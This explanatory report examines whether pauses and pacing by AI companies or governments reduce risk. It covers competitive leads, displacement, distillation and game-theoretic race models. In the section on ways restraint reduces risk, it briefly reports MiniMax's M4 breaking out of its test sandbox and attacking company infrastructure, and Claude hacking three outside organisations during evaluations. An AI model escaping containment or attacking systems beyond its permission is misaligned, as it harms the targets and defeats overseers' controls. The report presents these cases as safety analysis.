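# The effectiveness of company and national restraint in frontier AI development

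## What restraint means and who is competing

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, nearly all in the United States and China, and during 2026 several of those companies chose at times to go more slowly than they could have. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, said it had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Its competitors kept releasing models. Google's latest model that autumn was its fourth in roughly seven weeks, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. Three days after Anthropic's announcement, the Shanghai company MiniMax unveiled a new flagship model, M4 (Mediasat, *MiniMax Unveils M4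 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia*, 2026).

Whether Anthropic's delay made anyone safer depends on what the company stopped doing and whether somebody else did it instead. The same applies when a government slows its own developers by law.

Restraint here means a choice by a company or government to develop, release or use frontier AI more slowly or narrowly than it could. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, lists the cynical explanations for that summer's slowdowns, including that the companies had run out of computing capacity. If that was the reason, the slowdowns were not restraint, because the companies had no spare chips to use. A company that leaves spare chips idle to impress investors is restraining itself, since the definition does not depend on motive. American limits on chip sales to China do not count, because they slow another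 country's developers.

A pause is a temporary stop to a stated activity, such as training, evaluation or release. Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the same distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Under pacing as he describes it, training and technical progress continue, but companies have adequate time to make models safe, with outside evaluators to confirm it. He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic's delay is therefore a pause of one activity that the company undertook to pace development.

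### What a developer can hold back

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. Amodei said in an interview that it can take months and tens of thousands of specialised chips (summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*). Reinforcement learning follows. The model produces answers or attempts tasks, people or automatic checks score the results, and training shifts the model towards whatever scored well. Release means letting outsiders use the model, usually by sending requests to computers that the developer controls. Some developers also publish the model's weights, the trained parameters that determine its behaviour. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run or modify such an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take it back.

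Developers have held back, or proposed to, at five different points:

- A training run. Anthropic's delay is one case. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).
- Internal use. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models, reports Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same.
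- Release. OpenAI halted the rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.
- Access to dangerous functions. MiniMax weakened some of M4's hacking abilities in the public version and will offer a separate edition only to security research institutions that meet its requirements. Google limits the cybersecurity version of its newest model to defenders it trusts.
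- Scale. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, propose limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each successive threshold.

Forms of restraint differ a good deal in how much they prevent. A company that delays only pretraining can keep improving and selling its existing models. If a company withholds a finished model, thieves can still try to steal it, and the company's own researchers can still use it to build the next one.

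Who holds back also matters. Anthropic acted alone in November. Several companies can hold back together, by agreement or by one matching another. OpenAI's complaint about its September pause was that it had to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers kept to comparable standards. A government can bind every developer under its jurisdiction at once, including unwilling ones. According to a passage quoted on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the US government could already require American companies to pace frontier development and would need little time to set this up. Such an order would not apply to developers outside US jurisdiction.

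### The competitors

The leading developers in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make GPT, Claude and Gemini respectively. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also build large models. In September, Alberto judged in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI and Anthropic dominated the frontier and that others would struggle to catch them, though Google's run of autumn releases suggests it disagrees. Microsoft and Amazon each develop their own models but have also invested heavily in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and their chief executives have said they are comfortable with others taking the lead.

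The Chinese field is more crowded. It includes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (whose models are called Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen), Zhipu (GLM), Tencent (Hunyuan) and MiniMax. According to Osawa's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, three more large firms from other parts of the technology industry have joined. Many of these companies publish their models' weights. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls it the largest open model in the world. Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads over a year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Both outlets belong to the Chinese state or ruling party and have an interest in reporting success, but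 anyone can confirm that the weights are open by downloading them.

Most of these companies earn money by selling access to their models, through monthly subscriptions or through an API, a connection that other firms' software uses to send requests, which are billed by volume. In mid-2025 Anthropic earned most of its revenue through its API, while OpenAI relied more on ChatGPT, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). Chinese firms vary more. DeepSeek sells very cheap API access, Tencent gives away model weights and hopes to earn money from cloud services, and Alibaba offers its newest top model only by subscription, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*. Investors supply much of the rest of the companies' money. DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October, according to Peng's *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*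 (2026). Google designs its own chips and runs its own data centres, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, some of which also invest in them. Nvidia supplies chips to most of the American industry. Chinese developers use Nvidia chips where they can get them and increasingly use Huawei's and Alibaba's. Zhipu and DeepSeek have trained some models on Huawei hardware, according to *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances* in the state-run Global Times. The published results for MiniMax's M4 concern running a finished model on Chinese chips, which is easier than training one.

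### Five ways restraint could reduce risk

Restraint could lower risk in five ways: the developer's own system does no harm, frontier capabilities arrive later, people use the time gained for safety work, rivals copy the practice, or governments learn something that leads to a rule. Later sections test each against the evidence.

Preventing harm from a developer's own system is the only way restraint can work without anyone else's cooperation. This includes harm from models the public cannot use. By MiniMax's account, its M4 model chained together several software flaws during development, broke out of its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain it during tests) and attacked the company's own infrastructure. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three outside organisations. Pausing the tests would have prevented both events for as long as the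 pause lasted, but withholding the models from customers would not have, since both events took place before or outside any release. One company's caution, however, removes only that company's share of the danger.

Delaying the frontier would help everyone, including people who use other companies' products. A developer can cause this delay by holding back only if it would otherwise have set the frontier, and the gain can last no longer than its lead, the time by which it is ahead of the next developer. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If that is right, a leader that slows down may also slow the companies chasing it.

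A delay is worth little unless researchers use the extra time. Amodei says he saw no sense in the 2023 calls for a pause because nobody could say what to do with the extra months, as the models of the day were too weak to show the failures that researchers needed to study. He now thinks that current models provide plenty of this evidence, and that an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting a system to act in line with human values and intentions) could greatly reduce the risk. A six-week delay is about a ninth of the lower figure. However, Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei's argument also implies that safety research depends on having capable models to study, so a pause that comes too early could leave researchers with little to learn from.

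Anthropic has relied most on other companies copying its practices, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins because of some responsible practice, he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies take much more interest in the practice. His evidence is his own experience of hiring, which outsiders cannot readily check, but there is a public example. In September Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to that of an employee, and OpenAI soon made the same promise. The blogger thezvi, who wants far more restraint than Amodei does, welcomes both promises in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He adds that neither company has given evaluators the full access the term suggests, partly to protect trade secrets, so rivals may match a promise more closely than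 they match the practice.

Governments might learn from a company's restraint if the company explains what worried it. The clearest case so far is slightly different. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability made the dangers hard to dismiss, as the turning point for policymakers. On this account, they were persuaded by what the model could do, and Anthropic had to build it before anyone could see that. Restraint may have made the warning more credible, since a company that gives up revenue is less open to the charge of advertising, though that is a guess about how officials think. Amodei also notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. That is closer to governments learning from restraint, since a company adopts a practice and a government takes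 it up.

### Displacement and other ways to fail

The main objection to restraint is that rivals will carry out the restrained activity instead. Climate policy faces a similar problem. When one country puts a price on carbon dioxide, its steelmakers' costs rise, some buyers switch to steel from countries without a carbon price, and emissions there go up. Economists call this carbon leakage and measure it as the share of the domestic reduction that is offset abroad. If emissions fall by 100 tonnes at home and rise by 30 tonnes abroad, leakage is 30 percent and global emissions fall by 70 tonnes. The equivalent for AI is displacement, the share of the restrained activity that rivals carry out instead. Restraint has its full effect when displacement is zero, and at 100 percent rivals have replaced all of the restrained activity.

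Displacement can differ sharply between activities. If Anthropic withdrew a model from sale, displacement of ordinary use would probably be high, because many customers could move their routine programming work to a competitor within days. One alternative, MiniMax's M4, costs $3.10 per million tokens of output (a token is a fragment of a word). But MiniMax admits that M4 lags well behind the best models outside China. Tasks that only the very best models can do, including the most dangerous ones, would go undone until another developer reached that level.

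The analogy is imperfect because the danger of an AI model depends on who builds it and how, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. For example, if a rival's version of some activity carried twice the risk of the original, restraint would stop reducing total risk once displacement reached 50 percent, and would increase it beyond that point. If the rival's version were three times as risky, the break-even point would be a third. If the rival were more careful, restraint would make the world somewhat safer even with complete displacement.

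This is why the fear of a less careful developer taking the lead is so influential. Anthropic has used it to justify its own existence. In a statement quoted by Lawfare, the company argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to "cede that ground to developers less focused on safety". The argument is sound if its premises hold, but any developer that believes it is the careful one can make it, and if they all do, nobody slows down. The blogger thezvi also disputes how much the world gains from having Anthropic in the lead, since he considers even its standards badly inadequate.

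Restraint can also reduce a company's influence. Amodei holds that a leader does more than a follower to move others towards good practice, so a company that falls behind through caution may become less able to persuade others to be cautious. He adds in a footnote that companies not in the lead still have this effect, but more weakly. According to thezvi, that concession weakens the case for staying ahead, because a company that can set an example from second place need not drive the race in order to improve it. Neither of them measures how much influence a company loses with each place it drops, so it is hard to tell whether a developer should protect its lead or give some of it up to be more cautious.

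## How much time one developer's pause buys

A developer's lead limits the delay it can cause by stopping alone. This report illustrates that limit with its own simple arithmetic, not a published model.

Suppose the leading company would reach some level of capability on 1 January and its nearest rival would reach it on 1 April. The lead, L, is three months. If the leader pauses for a month and a half, it gets there in mid-February, still ahead of the rival, and the world sees that level of capability a month and a half late. If the leader pauses for six months, it gets there on 1 July, but the rival has already arrived on 1 April. The frontier has slipped by three months, and the rest of the pause has only changed which company is in front. For a pause of D months:

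*delay to the frontier = the smaller of D and L*

If a company is not in the lead, L is zero and its pause causes no delay, even if the pause makes its own systems safer.

So far the rival advances at the same speed whatever the leader does. Real rivals learn from the leader. Let f be the fraction of the rival's progress that depends on the leader's work, and assume the rival loses that fraction throughout the pause. In D months it then makes only (1 − f)D months' worth of progress, which puts it fD months behind its old schedule:

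*delay to the frontier = the smaller of D and L + fD*

With a lead of three months, the delays in months are:

| Length of pause | f = 0 | f = 0.25 | f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |

Copying makes no difference to the short pause, since the rival is too far behind to overtake the leader in six weeks. It matters much more in the long pause, where displacement is 50 percent if the rival copies nothing, 25 percent if f is 0.25, and zero if f is 0.5. The last two estimates are probably optimistic, because a rival three months behind still has some of the leader's earlier work to learn from when the pause begins, so it may not slow down right away.

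D usually needs adjusting too, because most pauses stop only part of the work. If large training runs produce two-thirds of a company's progress and smaller experiments continue, a six-month pause in large runs has an effective D of four months. Anthropic's six-week delay covers only pretraining. If its other research produces half of its progress, the effective D is three weeks.

The pause could buy less time than that. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post sharing the announcement, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining another model and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway. In that case, the effective D would be close to zero. Another commenter thought that a whistleblower would expose a sham pause after such a public claim.

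When a company holds back only a release, its research continues, so the effective D inside the company is zero. The public gets access later, and rivals cannot yet query the model and learn from its answers. A company that withholds releases may therefore lengthen its lead without slowing its own research.

### The distance between the leading companies

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days from March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models, including Claude 3 Opus, held first place for a median of about seven weeks.

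Seven weeks is not an estimate of L, for two reasons. First, Epoch counts models, so a company that replaces its own best model starts a new tenure. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until o1 replaced it and led for another 98, which kept the company in front for more than six months. Second, rivals can draw level without taking first place. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released on 23 April 2026, scores 161.3 on the index, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, scores 161.0. Their uncertainty ranges overlap almost entirely, so Anthropic had in effect caught up in a month and a half.

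In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei describes American frontier companies as "rarely more than a few months apart". That is a rough upper bound from someone who knows his own company's unreleased models but presumably not his competitors'. The three months in the table above would then be a fairly large lead. If L is a month and a half, a six-month pause by the leader buys only a month and a half without copying, or four and a half months if f is 0.5.

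A lead of that size would be just long enough to cover Anthropic's six-week pause, if Anthropic has such a lead. The effect depends on the lead it would have had when the delayed model came out, which no one can be sure of in advance because first place changes so often. If the model had an even chance of setting the frontier, the expected delay would be three weeks, before accounting for the work that continues during the pause.

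### How far behind Chinese and open-weight models are

If all the leading American companies stopped together, the relevant lead would be their lead over everyone else, mostly Chinese developers. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, a scientist at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic.

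Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Several groups have measured this lead or the lag of open-weight models, the best of which are now mostly Chinese. Epoch AI measures both with the ECI. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in five domains. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, giving models 70 narrow tasks and having them attack simulated computer networks.

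Two individual analysts used the index from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied it to Zhipu's GLM-5.2. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), a pseudonymous newsletter article, applied both that index and the ECI to Moonshot's Kimi K3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has the newest estimates, from September and October.

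| Date | Comparison | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | Chinese and US models, ECI | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, five domains | about 8 | CAISI |
| 29 May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models since January, ECI | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| Mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| 17 June 2026 | GLM-5.2, Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
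| July 2026 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 | *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 | *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* |
| 23 September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 | Epoch AI |
| 16 October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking version of the ECI | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |

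Much of the spread comes from the choice of test. CAISI puts DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, while on AISI's narrow tasks it matched a Claude model only five months older. But on AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, a 32-step chain that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier for hacking even when new. GLM-5.2 also lagged further on the network attack (nearly seven months) than on the narrow tasks (four). AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, but a real attacker needs to complete the whole chain.

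Kimi K3's lag is roughly three times as long on the ECI as on the Artificial Analysis index. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index's weight, which makes it a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general capability. The ECI estimates how difficult each benchmark is and finds the capability score that best predicts a model's results on all of them. The article's ECI figure for Kimi K3 is preliminary because it uses only the handful of results available within days of the launch.

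The headline figures can mislead because they measure how long ago the world's best model scored what the follower scores today. The L in the formula is the time until the follower reaches the leader's present level, which can be very different after a big jump at the frontier. The same article extrapolates that Moonshot and Zhipu would each match Claude Mythos Preview nearly nine months after its April launch, and its trend for Chinese models as a whole gives 11 months.

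Epoch AI's figures also suggest that a joint American pause might hold back the frontier for longer than the four-month lag of open-weight models in May. That lag corresponded to a gap of 8 ECI points. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points take about seven months. These are straight-line projections, however, and one unusually good Chinese model would make them wrong.

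It is unclear whether the lag is growing. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and a clearly shorter one in mid-2026. It warned that this narrowing did not predict whether open-weight models would match the latest jumps in hacking ability, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch's October figure of 6 to 7 months is consistent with the lag having grown again, but Epoch and AISI used different tests.

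### How followers catch up

Followers stay surprisingly close given how little computing power they have. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). An essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of one to two years. Most measured lags are eight months or less, so if that estimate is roughly right, followers are making up the difference in some other way.

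Competitors catch up partly by imitating the leader. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the structure of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies built their own within months, sometimes with several times less computing power. Just knowing that a method works helps. But even a company that understood a new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader keeps making progress in the meantime.

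Researchers who change jobs carry knowledge with them, but they move from followers to leaders as well as from leaders to followers. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after Epoch adjusts for purchasing power. The leaders can also copy the followers, most easily those that publish their weights.

Distillation probably helps followers more. In distillation, a company sends a stronger model a large number of requests and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model into smaller ones, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. The results depend on the size of the model being trained. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition, while a model distilled from it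 with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. Epoch guesses, on patchy evidence, that distillation reduces the computing power a follower needs by a factor of several but does not make up for a tenfold gap, partly because the follower still has to do its own reinforcement learning.

Anthropic says that Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones through large-scale distillation and loopholes in American export controls. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers and would gain from action against distillation and the loopholes, so its account needs outside confirmation.

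During a delay in training, rivals can go on distilling the developer's existing models. They lose only the next model's answers, and only from the date it would have been released. For a six-week delay in pretraining, f is therefore likely to be small at first. Withdrawing a model from sale, by contrast, would immediately cut off rivals' access to it.

Some followers may not depend much on the American leader. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* repeats a second-hand explanation that Chinese companies start from DeepSeek's open releases and close the remaining gap with their own later-stage training. If so, a pause at DeepSeek might slow them more than a pause at Anthropic.

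Theft of a model's weights would immediately eliminate the developer's lead in that model. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, considers China almost certain to keep using economic espionage and recruiting foreign talent to advance its AI industry. This forecast is general and does not document a theft of frontier weights. Amodei names better security for model weights as one of the two main purposes of Anthropic's delay. If six weeks of security work prevents a theft, it could preserve a lead of several months.

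More chips would speed up a follower whatever the leader did, so they reduce L over time but don't affect f. Chinese companies can smuggle chips, rent them through cloud services or wait for domestic production to improve. In April, Epoch AI thought the gap between American and Chinese models was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but was less sure about the longer run.

### When AI speeds up AI research

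Frontier companies can use their best models for their own research, and they can run more copies than a follower can. Epoch AI described the gains in April as noticeable at most, but expected them to grow within a few years and perhaps widen the capability gap even if the gap in computing power stayed the same.

At 14 ECI points a year, a three-month lead equals 3.5 points. If AI assistance doubled the pace of progress, it would equal 7. The formula would still give the same number of months of delay, provided the follower went through the same acceleration three months later, but each month would hold back twice as much capability. A pause would therefore be more useful at that stage, but a company that paused alone would also fall further behind in capability. After a six-month pause with no copying, the former leader would be three months behind, or 7 points at the doubled pace.

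Exemptions from a pause also matter more. A company that stops its large training runs but lets its models keep designing and testing improvements could make up much of the lost progress before the pause ends.

### Uneven capabilities and unseen models

One company's lead over another, L, varies by task. When Kimi K3 launched, it was level with Claude Fable 5 at writing GPU kernels, the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. But it was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A pause by the leading American companies would therefore have delayed the frontier far less in kernel writing than in mathematics, and good kernels speed up AI research.

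The time gained by a pause over hacking risks depends on how far other developers lag in hacking ability. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Developers' own results don't always help measure this lag. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks, none of which covered cybersecurity, biology or chemistry.

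Nearly all these estimates are also based on released models, while the frontier in the formula includes models that companies use only internally. In July, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic were probably holding back their most capable models, and offered a guess that longer safety testing at American companies might add another month to the true gap. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, and outsiders know even less about those. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company launched it on 7 April. The minimum delay that Anthropic announced in November is also six weeks.

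## When pausing is rational against a rival who may not

The delay formula in the previous section assumes that the rival keeps its old speed, or slows a little because it has less to copy. Real rivals also make decisions, which may depend on what they expect the leader to do. Game theory studies such decisions mathematically. Its models of an AI race are too simple to predict what Washington or Beijing will do, but they help show which beliefs make a pause sensible and which rule it out.

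In most of these models, two states compete to build superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work. Much of the reasoning also applies to two companies.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other player does. An equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing its choice alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use small payoff tables to set out the dispute about racing. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first and B's second. The numbers matter only as a ranking of each player's outcomes.

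People who favour racing usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind, a thought experiment that dates from the 1950s, according to RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025):

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by pausing. A therefore races whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. They end up with 2 each, although both would get 3 if they both paused. Promises to pause don't help, because each side gains by breaking its own.

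A trust game, also called an assurance game or stag hunt, looks similar but works differently:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a trust game, each side's best response is to do whatever the other does, so there are two equilibria: both pause or both race. A side that would pause if its rival did may still race if it doubts the rival will, because pausing alone is the worst outcome. Reassurance can therefore be enough to get both sides to pause, whereas a one-off prisoner's dilemma needs penalties or rewards that change the payoffs.

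Whether an AI race resembles a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game depends on how likely and how bad a catastrophe would be. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 online essay, gives a simple rule. Suppose a side that builds alone wins the prize unless its system causes a catastrophe, and a joint pause leaves the world as it is. If a catastrophe is *k* times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a trust game once the probability of catastrophe exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). That threshold is 10 percent for *k* = 9 and 1 percent for *k* = 99. The author thinks 9 is conservative, since losing control could mean extinction. A commenter replied that an ageing leader might hope superintelligence would greatly extend their life, which would make the prize bigger and *k* smaller.

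Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find a similar threshold in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two identical countries choose once, simultaneously, between a baseline strategy and a faster one that neglects risk, and exactly one of them develops AGI. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived downside of acceleration, both tend to accelerate. If the downside is greater, cooperation becomes more stable, though both countries may still accelerate.

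### How rivalry erodes precautions

The first formal model of an AI race, in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), addresses the narrower question of how many precautions a team would give up to win. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

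If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), up to the maximum of 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean fewer precautions. The risk of disaster also depends on what the teams know. With *e* = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
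| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge about rivals does harm because a leader that knows the size of its lead takes only the precautions that lead allows. With full information, its safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, the enmity between the teams, so it drops nearly all precautions when the runner-up is close. With two teams and full information, halving the enmity lowers the risk from 42 to 23 percent.

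When enmity is low and capability counts for little, however, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. With two teams and both *e* and μ at 0.5, the risk of disaster is 67 percent if they know both capabilities and 78 percent if each knows only its own. When teams know only their own capability and it counts for a lot, adding teams makes a disaster less likely, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can get in the way of building trust, and the teams in their model have no way to make agreements. Their finding that knowing rivals' capability can increase the risk is therefore a poor argument against letting rivals inspect each other under an agreement.

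The model cannot show whether fear of catastrophe would stop a state from racing, because in the model a state at full enmity considers a disaster no worse than its rival's victory.

### A model in which catastrophe can be worse than defeat

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, remove that limit. Their paper is a preprint that has not undergone peer review, and two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Two states, a leader and a laggard, each choose to race or pause. Four quantities describe their situation:

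- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and other resources. It is zero at parity.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control, *C*, is the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence, in multiples of the value of winning safely. It falls on both states.
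- Uncertainty, σ, determines how reliably the more capable state wins.

Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. If *W* = 1 and *C* = 3, the gap between losing safely and a catastrophe is three times the gap between winning safely and losing safely.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that wins while pausing causes none. They chose 15 percent after looking at surveys of AI researchers, in which median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 percent but many respondents see at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes on the scale of a permanent loss of control. Racing also makes a state faster. Against a pausing rival, it changes the odds of winning as much as adding 0.15 to the state's capability would.

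The appendix derives four thresholds for *C*, two for each state. One is the level at which a state will pause if its rival pauses, and the other is the level at which it will pause even if its rival races. The formulas are the same for leader and laggard if *r* is the 15 percent risk and *q* is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice:

*join a pausing rival if C ≥ (W/r)(1 − e^(−r/σ))q − 1*

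*pause against a racing rival if C ≥ ((1 − r)W/r)(e^(r/σ) − 1)q − 1*

(In these two formulas *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity.) The leader's rival wins with probability *q* = 1/(1 + e^(Δ/σ)), and the laggard's with probability *q* = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). With *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds come to 5.18*q* − 1 and 19.73*q* − 1. At parity *q* is one half. With a gap of 0.2 it is 0.12 for the leader and 0.88 for the laggard. Here are the lowest values of *C* at which each state pauses:

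| *W* | σ | Gap | Leader joins | Leader alone | Laggard joins | Laggard alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.59 | 8.86 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | any | 1.35 | 3.56 | 16.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.81 | 5.91 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | any | 0.65 | 2.19 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.76 | 2.16 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | any | 0.70 | 1.57 | 3.63 |

When the two states are at parity, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, Roussel and colleagues distinguish three cases by the value of *C*. Below about 1.6, both states race (Preemption). Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a trust game (Trust). Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does (Safe Harmony).

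The gap between 1.6 and 8.9 is wide because pausing alone achieves so little when the two states are evenly matched. If both race, each has a 50 percent chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent. If one stops, its chance of winning drops to 18 percent, but the risk falls only to 12 percent because the rival still racing will probably win. Joining a rival that has already stopped is a much better trade-off, because the state's chance of winning falls from 82 to 50 percent but a 12 percent risk disappears.

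If one state instead leads by 0.2, both race only when *C* is below 1.35. Between 1.35 and about 3.6 the leader pauses and the laggard races, which the paper calls Subversion. The laggard races because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Above 3.6 both pause. There is no trust game at this gap, because the leader will pause alone at a lower *C* than the laggard needs to join. Setting the two thresholds equal shows that Subversion replaces Trust at a gap of about 0.13, slightly less than the 0.15 that racing adds to a state's capability.

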